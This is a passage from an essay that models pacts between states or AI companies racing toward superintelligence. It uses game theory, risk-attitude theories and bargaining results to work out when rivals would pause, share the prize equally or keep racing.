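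Katzke and Futerman also give an example that goes the other way. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control. It thinks that if it doesn't build, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers equally bad. It therefore builds. It would not build if an agreement reduced the chance of China building to less than 10 percent.

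Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before two states will pause. In their model, racing has a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing has none. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. They measure the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale, so a harm of 2 is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

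A state that races while its rival pauses improves its chance of winning. If the two are evenly matched, its chance rises from 50 to about 82 percent under the paper's main settings, leaving its rival with about 18 percent. The level of catastrophe that would persuade a state to pause therefore depends on what its rival is doing. The table shows the minimum level for evenly matched states, calculated from the paper's formulas.

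| Situation | Pause if the rival also pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, and more uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser still gets 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first situation, if a catastrophe costs less than 1.6, both states race. If it costs more than 8.9, both pause. Between those figures, they pause if they trust each other and race if they don't. Greater uncertainty lowers both figures because a burst of speed is less likely to decide the outcome. Guaranteeing something to the loser also favors pausing, and if losing were as good as winning, the states would prefer to pause however small the cost of a catastrophe.

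The assumption that pausing removes the danger completely makes these results fairly favorable to restraint. The 15 percent figure is also a judgment. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes.

Pausing does not remove the gamble either, because one state still wins in the end. If two evenly matched states both pause, each still has a 50 percent chance of losing. With square-root utility, a mutual pause is worth 0.50 to each state, while a mutual pause combined with an equal share is worth 0.71. A pause and an equal share solve different problems, so two states could want both.

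### When the danger doesn't deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion. In its model, the race is already under way, and each side must decide whether to deploy its system or let its rival deploy first. A catastrophe would harm both sides equally, whoever caused it.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that deployment costs 10 and has a 70 percent chance of going safely, and that each side would lose 200 in a catastrophe. The side that deploys first expects 70 percent of the prize, minus 60 for the risk of catastrophe and 10 for deployment. The other side gets no prize but still expects to lose 60. The 60 cancels out when a contender compares the two positions, so going first is better whenever the prize is worth more than about 14. But the first mover will lose on average unless the prize is worth at least 100.

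If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 200, the first mover would need a prize of about 443 to break even, but the contenders would still rush to deploy for any prize above 14. Tan calls the range of prizes for which they deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region," and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

The threshold calculation shows why these models reach different conclusions. If a pact cuts the risk from 30 to 10 percent, the danger is a reason to sign. But if the risk is 30 percent with or without the pact, a risk-neutral contender compares 0.7 × p with 0.7 × 0.5, and its threshold returns to 0.50. A shared danger therefore favors a pact only if signing reduces it. Tan assumes that a contender that waits will face the same danger from its rival, while in the models of restraint both sides can hold back. He attributes part of the difference to timing, since some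 models of cooperation describe a choice that states make before a race begins.

Sharing the prize also reduces the temptation to rush in Tan's model, but the shares have to be almost equal, because even a small advantage to going first can tempt a contender when the prize is enormous. With an equal split, a contender that goes first gains nothing and still loses 10, so neither side would hurry, however valuable the prize. In the example, the second mover would need about 46 percent of the prize to stop the contenders from deploying before it was worthwhile for them jointly. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000, the second mover would need about 49 percent.

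An equal split wouldn't remove every reason to rush. Tan considers contenders that trust their own safety work more than their rival's. Suppose one believes its system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance. It thinks deploying first would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. If it values avoiding a catastrophe at 200, that reduction is worth 40, four times the cost of deployment, and it would be worth more if the contender feared a catastrophe more. It would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing, so sharing the prize couldn't persuade it to wait.

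Contenders affect the danger more directly in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady pace. There is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and the danger then tends to grow with the gap. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Suppose two tied firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if they raced and by 5 percent if they slowed to the pace of safety research. In the simplest version of the model, the yearly risk is constant once AI is ahead of safety. If that risk is more than 5 percent, both firms do better by slowing down, because the extra growth is worth less than the extra danger.

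A firm can't use that comparison to predict what its rival will do. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is low, self-interested firms can only end up racing, and when it is high, a race can't last because the leader would rather stop. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms could settle into either racing or restraint. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research is faster or firms care more about future profits. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

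## How do attitudes to risk change the answer?

Most of the thresholds so far assume that contenders have square-root or logarithmic utility. Nobody has measured the utility function of a government or an AI company, and the choice of function matters a great deal. A contender that is very afraid of losing may accept half of the prize even when it is likely to win, while one that wants everything may refuse that offer even when it will probably lose. Rawls and Harsanyi had a similar disagreement about how people behind a veil of ignorance should choose.

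### The worst position or the average?

Buchak's *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017) illustrates the disagreement with a person who could leave a dull, steady job to join a start-up. The steady job has a utility of 4. The start-up has a 20 percent chance of failure (a utility of 1), a 50 percent chance of moderate success (4), a 29 percent chance of great success (6) and a 1 percent chance of spectacular success (7). Its average utility is 4.01, so Harsanyi's chooser would slightly prefer the start-up. Rawls's chooser follows *maximin*, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is best, and keeps the steady job.

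The same numbers can describe a society in which 20 percent of people have a utility of 1, 50 percent have 4, and so on. Harsanyi would rank this society slightly above one in which everybody has 4, and Rawls would rank it below.

Rawls's rule is cautious partly because his parties, unlike Harsanyi's, can't assign probabilities to the positions they might end up in. Contenders in an AI race fall between these two cases, since they can estimate their odds roughly but not reliably.

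A contender that followed maximin would sign any pact that gave it more than the loser of a race would keep, even if it had a 99 percent chance of winning. It would also prefer equal shares, because any other division of a fixed total makes the smallest share smaller. Harsanyi's rule favors equal shares only if each extra unit of resources is worth less than the last. If two people have square-root utility, their average utility is about 0.71 when they split everything equally and 0.5 when one of them takes it all. If their utility is linear, every division gives the same average, so the rule does not favor equality.

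These comparisons assume that the chooser doesn't know which share will be theirs. A pact can create the same uncertainty if it gives shares to "the winner" and "the loser" instead of naming the parties. Suppose two evenly matched contenders with square-root utility consider giving the winner 80 percent and the loser 20 percent. Each expects a utility of about 0.67, compared with 0.71 from an equal split. Both prefer an equal split to every other pact of this kind. But if a pact gives 55 percent to the United States by name, the United States knows it will get the larger share and will prefer 55 percent to 50.

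### Caution about the odds

In standard expected utility theory, people avoid gambles only because extra gains matter less to them than losses of the same size. Buchak thinks a person could value every extra unit equally and still avoid gambles, because they care more about what happens if things go badly than about what happens if they go well.

Buchak's theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since the person is certain to get at least that much. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of getting it. Her example is a person whose weight is the square of the probability. The start-up gives this person a utility of at least 1, with an 80 percent chance of at least 3 more (weighted at 0.64), a 30 percent chance of 2 more on top of that (0.09), and a 1 percent chance of a final 1 (0.0001).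 The total is about 3.1, well below the steady job's 4. Someone more drawn to good outcomes could use the square root of the probability as the weight, and would value the start-up at about 4.9.

Both people are right about the odds. The cautious one knows that the chance of doing better than the worst outcome is 80 percent, but gives less weight to benefits that may not arrive. Maximin is the extreme case, in which an uncertain benefit counts for nothing. Buchak thinks a wide range of weights is reasonable, but not all. A person who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be consistent, but most of us would say they give the worst case too much weight.

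Under this theory, a contender that squares its probability p of winning the race values racing at p² instead of p, where the whole prize is worth 1. If its utility is linear, it values half the prize at 0.5, so it accepts an equal pact when p² is at most 0.5, or when p is at most about 0.71. A contender with square-root utility that doesn't square its probability has the same threshold. One that has square-root utility and also squares its probability has a threshold of about 0.84.

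The two kinds of caution have different effects if the loser keeps something. Suppose the winner of a race would get 60 percent of the prize and the loser 40 percent. With square-root utility, the threshold falls from 0.71 to about 0.53, because losing is no longer much worse than an equal split. With linear utility and squared probabilities, it stays at 0.71, because an equal split is still exactly midway between losing and winning. A generous minimum for the loser therefore removes most of the reason for a pact if contenders are cautious because each extra resource matters less to them, but none of it if they are cautious because they give more weight to bad outcomes.

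### How quickly do extra resources lose their value?

Bostrom and colleagues cite a preference for certain control of one's own life over a small chance of controlling ten lives. This is convincing for private individuals, but a person's own life is a special case. The preference is weak evidence of how much a government that has already secured its own territory would value control of the rest of the world, or of other planets.

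Suppose that 80 percent of a government's utility comes from the safety and comfort of its people, which would take only 1 percent of the prize, and the other 20 percent rises in proportion to its share. If the whole prize has a utility of 1, half of it has a utility of 0.9. A government that would get nothing if it lost will therefore accept a pact to split the prize equally if its chance of winning is at most 90 percent. If it expects to keep 1 percent after losing, its people will be safe and comfortable whoever wins. Only the other 20 percent of its utility is then at stake, so it will accept the pact only if its chance of winning is at most 50 percent.

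Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a similar effect of great wealth. People first buy things that matter less to them the more they have, such as food and comfort, and then spend on whatever loses its value most slowly. If AI makes decision-makers millions of times richer, even a weak preference that never fades could govern nearly all of their spending. The essay gives reasons to doubt that this would make rich people altruistic, since a selfish person might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies for their own sake.

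Forethought also points to billionaires, who own about $16 trillion. A 5 percent return would bring them $800 billion a year, but they give away only around $50 billion. This is weak evidence that wealth doesn't make people altruistic. It also suggests that people with far more than they can consume still have reasons to keep the rest, but it doesn't show whether they are averse to risk.

On some moral views, value also increases linearly with resources, without limit. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) gives the example of views on which each region of space adds its own value, whatever happens elsewhere. Civilization could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so on such a view a wonderful society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. A 0.001 percent chance of a nearly perfect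 future, with extinction otherwise, would be far better than a guaranteed utopia confined to our solar system. People who hold this view might still refuse the gamble because they also believe it is wrong to take such extreme risks.

Many people find this conclusion absurd and decide that value must have an upper limit. But MacAskill argues that a view with the most natural kind of limit, one on the value of the entire universe, is still linear in practice. The universe may contain many other civilizations, so everything humanity could do is probably a tiny part of the total, and a small enough section of any smooth curve is almost straight. Returns fall quickly only if the limit applies to humanity's own contribution and is fairly low, and MacAskill thinks such views have serious problems.

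A contender that held one of these linear views would be risk-neutral, so it would refuse a half share if its chance of winning were above 50 percent, unless the pact also made a catastrophe less likely. Few governments plan for distant galaxies, so they would probably still accept half at higher odds. But a small group of people who do hold such a view could set a company's policy.

Returns to controlling more of the world can even rise. A movement that wants to rid the world of rival ideologies might consider half of the world less than half as good as all of it. The same is true of anyone who mainly wants to have more than a rival. MacAskill calls moral views with rising returns very implausible, because they imply accepting a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly faster. But a contender could still have such ambitions, even if they are implausible as a moral theory.

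If utility is the square of the share, half of the prize is worth 0.25 and a fair coin toss for all of it is worth 0.5, so two evenly matched contenders with this utility would both prefer the toss. In *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, Volij and Winter (2002) note that when two risk-lovers bargain over a dollar, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for the whole dollar. Such contenders could still benefit from a pact, because a real coin toss would give them the same odds as a race, without the danger. But they would have to agree that the loser would submit, which is the opposite of an equal-weight target.

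| Contender's attitude | Highest win odds at which it accepts half | Smallest sure share it accepts at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root utility and squared odds | 0.84 | 6% |
| Square-root utility | 0.71 | 25% |
| Linear utility and squared odds | 0.71 | 25% |
| Linear utility | 0.50 | 50% |
| Share-squared utility | 0.25 | 71% |

### When one side fears losing more than the other

Suppose that two contenders have even odds of winning, but one has linear utility and the other, more cautious, has square-root utility. The linear party needs at least 50 percent of the prize to give up the race, while the cautious party will accept as little as 25 percent. An equal split therefore gives the linear party no gain over racing, and the cautious party gets all of the benefit of avoiding the gamble. Nash bargaining gives the linear party about 63 percent and the cautious one 37 percent. Giving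 each party its minimum and splitting the rest evenly produces almost the same result.

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that this is a general pattern. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates the result: if one bargainer is more risk averse than another across all possible outcomes, every opponent gets a better deal from the more risk-averse one. This holds for Nash bargaining and for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the highest utility each could hope for.

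The usual explanation is that every demand for a little more might make the talks fail. A bargainer who has a decent offer and little use for anything beyond it risks a lot for little gain by holding out.

Rausser and Simon found that the result depends on one kind of caution, the fear of gambles that could end in a breakdown of the talks or in something about as bad. This fear weakens a bargainer, but a bargainer can be more cautious than another about almost every other gamble and still get a better deal. In an AI negotiation, a breakdown means a race. A government that is bold in trade and diplomacy but very afraid of a race would therefore be in a weak position, and its rival would have reason to appear unafraid of one.

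A more reckless rival can demand a larger share. If two contenders are equally likely to win the race, one whose utility is the square of its share would insist on at least 71 percent. A contender with square-root utility would accept the remaining 29 percent, because its minimum is 25 percent. Both would prefer this deal to a race, but it rewards the first contender for wanting total victory.

The economist Martin Osborne studied a bargaining model in which neither side is sure of the other's attitude to risk. He found that a person may want to appear more risk averse than he is, and that when one person becomes more risk averse, his opponent can end up worse off.

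A contender with linear utility can still lose out by being cautious about the odds. If it squares its odds, it would value an evenly matched race at only 25 percent of the prize, and against an ordinary linear rival it would again end up with about 37 percent. Volij and Winter studied bargainers with linear utility whose caution lies entirely in how they weight the odds, and found that if both are risk averse, making either more cautious doesn't change the Nash solution. Peters and Köbberling, in *The Effect of Decision Weights in Bargaining Problems*, likewise found that caution about odds and diminishing returns can have opposite effects on a bargain. But in Volij and Winter's model, two people who fail to agree get nothing, so there are no odds to be cautious about, whereas contenders who fail to agree face a gamble.

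Risk aversion can help a bargainer when the agreement is risky. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, considered agreements that might leave one side worse off than if it had not signed. The more risk averse that side is, the better the terms it needs before it will agree. An AI pact might well be risky in this way. If the contender with square-root utility thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival will win, break the pact and leave it nothing, it will need a promise of at least 39 percent instead of 25 percent.

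Differences in attitude to risk can also benefit both sides when the size of the prize is uncertain. Forethought imagines Annie, who has linear utility, and Bob, whose utility is logarithmic. Each has an even chance of receiving 100 units or 10, depending on whether the future is rich or poor for both of them. Bob values this gamble the same as a sure 31.6 units. They agree that he will pay her 30 units if the future is rich and she will pay him 8 if it is poor. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66 units, and Bob now values his gamble the same as a sure 35.5 units or so.

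When the size of the prize is uncertain, fixed half shares expose both contenders to the same risk. If one wants a safe minimum and the other wants as much as possible, both will prefer a deal that gives the cautious one a larger share of a small prize and a smaller share of a large one, because the other will accept more risk in return for a larger expected amount. *Convergence and Compromise* describes an extreme version, in which people who want a familiar kind of utopia receive the Milky Way and people with linear values receive every other reachable galaxy. Each group would consider its future close to the best possible, despite the hugely unequal shares.

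### Whose attitude counts?

People within a country or company differ in their attitudes to risk. Suppose a government has a 65 percent chance of winning the race. Citizens with square-root utility will want it to accept an equal pact, but a president with linear utility will want to race. They could also view losing differently, since the citizens might expect a tolerable life under the rival while the president would expect to lose power or worse.

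Buchak thinks that when you make a decision for somebody else, you should follow his attitude to risk if you know it. If you don't, you should assume that he is as cautious as a reasonable person could be, even if most people would take the risk, as long as a sizable minority would refuse it. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and you can't tell whether he has a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle much worse. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but would slightly soothe a pulled muscle. You might choose heat for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for him.

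Buchak defends the rule by considering what you could say to the injured person afterward. "It might have been a spasm" is a poor excuse if heat makes the injury worse, but "it might have been a pulled muscle" is a fairly good one if ice fails to help. She allows that you should use heat if a pulled muscle is extremely unlikely. By the same reasoning, a government that doesn't know how its citizens feel about gambling with the country's future should lean toward a pact, unless the terms are too poor.

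Buchak also extends this rule to the design of a whole society. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, points out that her argument depends on a version of Harsanyi's assumption that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that her method can recommend choices that everyone affected would oppose.

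A small example illustrates Nebel's objection. Ann can have a sure utility of 30 or an even chance of 100 or 0. Ben will have 100 if she takes the sure option and 99 if she gambles. If everyone is risk-averse and squares the chance of doing better, Ann values the gamble at 25, so she and Ben both prefer the sure option. But someone behind a veil, with an equal chance of being either of them, values the sure option at 47.5 and the gamble at about 55.8, and so would choose the gamble for Ann. Because Ben does well either way, the gamble carries only a one-in-four chance of getting 0 from behind the veil, while Ann's own chance is one in two.

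This objection makes it harder to argue that a leader can work out what a whole population should want by imagining being a random member of it. It doesn't affect a contender that simply applies Buchak's theory to its own odds.

The people who run AI companies may be less cautious than the people their decisions affect. Bostrom and colleagues note that even a perfectly diversified investor could lose a place at the top to an upstart who made a huge bet and won. If companies get ahead by making bold bets, the people running the leading ones are likely to include some with unusually little fear of losing.

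Their investors can be insured without a pact if they own shares in competing companies. Suppose that two evenly matched companies are competing, and an investor owns 10 percent of each. The investor will receive a tenth of the prize whoever wins. A founder who owns 20 percent of one company will receive either a fifth of the prize or nothing, which averages to the same amount. But a founder with square-root utility would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 5 percent of the prize. The investor still has a reason to want a pact, because a race that caused a catastrophe would destroy both holdings.

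Few people can protect themselves in this way. Bostrom and colleagues point out that stealth start-ups and many private companies aren't open to ordinary investors, that markets may change too quickly for investors to adjust, and that a whole country can depend on one industry. Shares would also be worthless if the winner ignored contracts and property rights. An investor who owns part of every company gets a share of the profits whoever wins, but no guarantee about whose values the winning system will serve.

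### Unknown odds and feared rivals

Many people prefer gambles with known odds to gambles with unknown odds, an attitude that economists call *ambiguity aversion*. One simple version is to judge each option by the lowest odds that seem realistic. Suppose that two contenders with linear utility each think their own odds of winning are between 40 and 60 percent. If each counts only on 40 percent, each will accept any guaranteed share above that, and together they need 80 percent of the prize. The other 20 percent is a surplus, even though linear utility means that neither is averse to ordinary risk.

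Ambiguity aversion can also make contenders refuse a pact, since nobody knows the odds that an untested agreement will hold. If a contender thinks a pact to split the prize equally between two sides has a 60 to 100 percent chance of holding, and expects nothing if it fails, it will use the lowest estimate and count on only 30 percent of the prize from signing. It would then prefer to race if it counted on more than 30 percent from racing.

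Contenders may also fear what a rival would do with power. Whether this gives them a reason to agree on equal shares depends on what they fear. Suppose a contender with linear utility values winning everything at 1 and losing at −1 instead of 0, because it thinks the rival's rule would be terrible.

If one side fears that the rival will oppress that side's people, a guaranteed half of the prize would protect them. An equal pact is then worth 0.5, and the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.75. If it instead objects equally to every resource the rival controls, giving the rival half of the prize does half the harm. An equal pact is then worth 0, midway between winning and losing, and the threshold stays at 0.50 however much that side hates the rival's values.

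If the contender fears atrocities that are about as bad on a small scale as on a large one, an equal pact brings nearly all of the harm and is worth −0.5. The threshold falls to 0.25, so the contender will race even as the underdog. MacAskill describes moral views that come close to this. They add up the good and the bad in the world separately and cap each total. On a natural model of these views, a future falls well short of the best if even one part in 10²² of its resources goes toward bad things.

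Agreeing on shares alone can't remove this kind of fear, but an agreement could also include rules on what each side may do with its share. Forethought suggests restricting uses of resources that others would regard as major harms or wrongs. In this example, a ban that reliably prevented the atrocities would raise the contender's threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 without changing the shares.

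## What happens to the argument as one project pulls ahead?

The examples so far hold each contender's odds fixed, but in a real race the odds would change with every breakthrough, setback and new source of computing power. Insurance loses its value as one side pulls ahead, because a contender that is almost sure to win has little to insure against, and its rivals have little to offer in exchange.

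Forethought calculates how quickly this happens to its two powers, which have logarithmic utility and compete for 10,000 units. The table shows the surplus as a share of the total and the smallest share the leader would accept instead of racing. It also gives both figures for two contenders with square-root utility, who get nothing if they lose.

| Odds | Surplus (Forethought's example) | Leader's minimum | Surplus (square-root utility) | Leader's minimum |
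|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 98% | 1% | 50% | 25% |
| 90:10 | 60% | 40% | 18% | 81% |
| 95:5 | 37% | 63% | 9.5% | 90% |
| 99:1 | 9% | 91% | 2% | 98% |

Unless one side is certain to win, some deal is better for both sides than racing, but the deals become very lopsided as one project pulls ahead. In Forethought's example, a trailing power facing 99-to-1 odds would settle for about 0.01 percent of the total.

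As one project pulls ahead, it starts to reject an equal split long before the surplus from a deal runs out. With square-root utility, the leader refuses half of the prize once its chance of winning passes 71 percent. At odds of 75 to 25, the surplus is still 37.5 percent of the prize, but the two sides can only get it by agreeing to unequal shares.

### Why the surplus shrinks on average

Forethought also shows that the surplus tends to shrink over time, whatever the odds are today. Its proof combines two facts. One is that today's odds are the best forecast of tomorrow's. If both powers expected the United States to have a 60 percent chance next month, they would already put its chance at 60 percent. News can still push the odds a long way, but the possible rises and falls balance out on average. (Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale.)

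The other fact is that the surplus is a concave function of the odds, so its graph is shaped like a hill. If p is the chance that the United States wins, the surplus is

10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)).

The two amounts subtracted are the powers' certainty equivalents. Each ten-point increase in the leader's odds multiplies its certainty equivalent by about 2.5, so it rises by 954 units when the odds go from 70 to 80 percent and by 2,396 units when they go from 80 to 90 percent. From a given starting point, moving further from even odds therefore removes more surplus than moving the same distance toward them would add.

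For example, suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance of building superintelligence first, and a big experiment will soon move this to 70 or 90 percent, with equal probability. The surplus today is 8,409 units. After the experiment it will be 9,353 if the chance falls to 70 percent and 6,016 if it rises to 90 percent. The average is 7,685, so both sides should expect the surplus to fall by 724 units.

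Other kinds of risk aversion give the same result. With square-root utility, the surplus is 2p(1 − p) of the prize, which is also largest at even odds and shrinks as one contender pulls ahead. Two contenders with linear utility who agree on the odds have no surplus, whatever those odds are, so insurance is no reason for them to hurry.

### Who gains by waiting?

Forethought finds that if the powers will divide the surplus evenly whenever they sign, the trailing side prefers to sign early rather than wait and hope to catch up, while the leader gains by waiting.

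In the example above, signing before the experiment would give the leader 5,789 units and its rival 4,211. If they waited and the odds became 90 to 10 in the leader's favor, the leader would get 6,989 and its rival 3,011. If the odds became 70 to 30, they would get 5,308 and 4,692. The trailing side would therefore gain 482 units if its odds improved and lose 1,200 if they worsened. On average, waiting would move 359 units from the trailing side to the leader.

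The two sides can still agree if they use a side payment. The trailing side can offer the leader 6,148 units today, which is what the leader would get on average by waiting. The leader would accept, because a risk-averse party prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. The trailing side would keep 3,852 units, which is also its average from waiting, and would avoid the risk too. Any two risk-averse parties who agree on the odds can do this, because they can always replace a later deal that depends on the news with its average outcome today.

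Forethought describes the lost surplus as the source of this payment, which overstates the loss from delay. The two sides will divide 10,000 units whenever they sign, and the surplus falls only because the leader's minimum has gone up. The loss from waiting comes from the extra uncertainty about the terms. In the example, this makes waiting worth about 6,091 units to the leader and 3,759 to its rival, so together they lose around 150 units, or 1.5 percent of the total.

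The more the contenders might learn about who will win before their next chance to sign a pact, the more urgent it is to sign one now. If the odds are even today and will soon be 90 to 10 one way or the other, waiting is worth 4,587 units to each side, compared with the 5,000 each could have by signing now. Waiting until one side has won is worth only 100.

### How the terms and the enforcement matter

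Whether the leader has a reason to wait before signing an agreement depends on the rule for dividing the surplus and on the utility function. With square-root utility, dividing the surplus evenly gives each side a share equal to its odds of building superintelligence first. The leader's expected share is then the same whenever it signs, so waiting only adds risk and nobody gains from it.

A strict rule of equal shares can also give the leader a reason to delay signing. A contender with square-root utility and a 70 percent chance of winning would barely prefer half of the prize, with a utility of 0.71, to racing, with an expected utility of 0.70. But if its chance of winning is equally likely to become 60 or 80 percent soon, it does better to wait. It can then sign in the first case and race in the second, for an average utility of 0.75. Waiting lowers the trailing side's expected utility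 from 0.71 to 0.45. The trailing side would gladly compensate the leader for signing now, but the rule prevents it from offering a larger share. It would have to offer something else, such as trade concessions or access to chips.

The case for signing early also depends on a pact made now holding as well as one made later. Forethought concedes that monitoring and enforcement methods would be relatively untested early on. If two evenly matched contenders with square-root utility sign an equal pact that has a 60 percent chance of holding, and go back to racing if it fails, the pact is worth 0.62 to each. Waiting a year for a pact with a 90 percent chance of holding is worth 0.69, as long as neither side's odds of winning pass 71 percent in the meantime. Better enforcement could therefore justify some delay, though the chance of learning who is likely to win would be a reason not to wait.

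Without enforcement, a leader may be unable to pay a laggard to stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a race in which two rivals build up knowledge over time and can respond to each other's moves. In their model, regular payments don't work, because once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer race effectively and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. A single large payment fails too, since the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

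Stafford and Trager find that the leader can avoid a race by sharing some of its discoveries, which keeps the laggard strong enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing. They compare this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get help with civilian nuclear power. When the prize for finishing first is large, sharing can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. If it is too large, the laggard can't compel the leader to make a deal.

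This differs from insurance, which is most valuable when the odds are even. But the trailing contender in this model gives up the main prize in return for smaller benefits, so the model describes what that contender could still get after losing any chance of an equal split.

### News that comes too early

Information can destroy the chance to insure. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) imagined an economy with a single good, corn, whose harvest depends on which of two states of the world occurs. People can trade claims to corn in each state before they know which one will occur.

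Suppose one farmer's field produces corn only in wet years and a neighbor's only in dry years. If they agree to split whatever grows, both will eat every year. But if a perfect forecast predicts a wet year before they make this agreement, the neighbor has nothing to offer. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider *not* to reveal the future before they had finished trading.

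Ann and Ben would each pay up to $6.25 to keep the result of their coin toss secret until they had agreed to pool the money. Forethought's two powers would likewise each give up as many as 4,900 of the 5,000 units they would get from an equal pact. The surplus shrinks gradually for the same reason, as each piece of news removes some of the uncertainty that the parties could have insured against.

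People sometimes act on this reasoning. *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* (Hatchondo, 2005) cites a survey of relatives of people with a hereditary form of breast and ovarian cancer. When researchers offered them a free test for the gene, 57 percent declined, and one reason they gave was that they might lose their health insurance.

The order of events matters most. Hatchondo quotes the economist John Marshall's finding that news does no harm if people have insured themselves before it arrives, but that they would pay to suppress or delay it if it arrives first. Similarly, an enforceable pact would survive a neutral body's assessment of who was ahead if the parties signed it before the assessment came out. If the assessment came out first, it might make an equal pact impossible.

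Information also has value apart from its effect on insurance. In Hirshleifer's economy, a public forecast is useful if farmers can still change what they plant, and this gain must be weighed against the lost insurance. *The Two Faces of Information*, a more recent economics paper, likewise finds that public information helps people protect themselves but makes it harder for them to insure one another. A country that learned it was going to lose the race could form alliances or improve its defenses. But these would do little against a winner with a decisive strategic advantage, so the country would gain more from an agreement with the likely winner than from a warning.

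Private information can do harm as well. In Hirshleifer's economy, somebody who secretly knows that a state won't occur can sell worthless claims on that state at other people's expense. Likewise, a project that had secretly hit a dead end would be eager to sign a pact for equal weight based on the old odds, and its rivals would have reason to distrust its eagerness.

This distrust can prevent an equal pact that both sides would have signed earlier. For example, two contenders with square-root utility may be evenly matched until one privately learns whether its odds of winning are 20 or 80 percent. It will refuse half of the prize if its odds are 80 percent and accept if they are 20 percent. The other side can therefore infer from an acceptance that its own odds are 80 percent, so it will refuse as well. They could still agree on unequal shares.

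### When both sides expect to win

The surplus calculations assume that the contenders agree on the odds. Two rivals who each claim a 65 percent chance, as in the earlier example, could together demand more than the whole prize. If both put their own odds at 70 percent, no deal is possible with linear utility. With square-root utility, each needs 49 percent of the prize, so an equal split is still possible, but the surplus is only 2 percent.

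The table shows how much of the prize the two sides need in total when both are equally confident. A deal is possible only if the total is below 100 percent.

| Each side's estimate of its own odds | Linear utility | Square-root utility | Logarithmic utility (Forethought's example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 2% |
| 60% | 120% | 72% | 5% |
| 70% | 140% | 98% | 13% |
| 80% | 160% | 128% | 32% |
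| 90% | 180% | 162% | 80% |

Disagreement about who will win can also make a deal easier to reach. If two contenders with linear utility each put their own chance of winning at 30 percent, each would accept 30 percent of the prize, which leaves a surplus of 40 percent even though neither is averse to risk. But mutual pessimism seems less likely among governments and companies that have chosen to race.

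A government might not have a single estimate of who will win, either. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders within one government work with different models of what is uncertain. The terms a country accepts may depend on whose estimate reaches the negotiators.

Two overconfident rivals would usually prefer a pact that favors the winner to one that gives both equal weight. Suppose both have square-root utility, both put their own odds of winning at 70 percent, and they can agree in advance on the winner's and loser's shares. Racing has a utility of 0.70 for each, and an equal split has a utility of 0.71. The pact they like best gives the winner about 84 percent and the loser 16 percent, which each values at 0.76. Each side thinks it will probably get the larger share, as when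 two people bet on a match.

Such a pact would also do less to stop the contenders from racing. In the earlier example of two projects tempted to neglect safety, a 70–30 split between winner and loser was already too unequal to remove the temptation.

A shared assessment of the race could help rivals who disagree. Hatchondo studied an economy in which richer people, who mind risk less, would normally insure poorer people by buying their risky assets. But in his model the poor tend to be more optimistic about those assets than the rich, and so less willing to sell them. Better information makes their beliefs more similar, which encourages insurance, but it also leaves less uncertainty to insure against, and either effect can be larger.

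The same is true of two contenders who both put their own odds at 70 percent and have square-root utility. If an assessment convinces them that the odds are even, the surplus rises from 2 to 50 percent of the prize. At 70 to 30, the surplus is 42 percent, and the leader will still barely accept half. At 95 to 5, the surplus is 9.5 percent, and the leader will refuse an equal split. They would benefit most from an assessment good enough to correct their overconfidence but too rough to identify a clear winner.

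The contenders may well agree to an assessment for the wrong reasons. Hirshleifer gives the example of a horse race that costs $100 to run, although knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. If several owners are each convinced that their own horse is the fastest and expect to make $90 by betting on it, they will pay for the race together. Similarly, two overconfident contenders would both welcome an independent evaluation before negotiating, since each would expect it to improve its terms, but at least one would be disappointed. The AI race itself may be an enormously expensive way of finding out who was right.

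### Does knowing who is ahead make a race safer?

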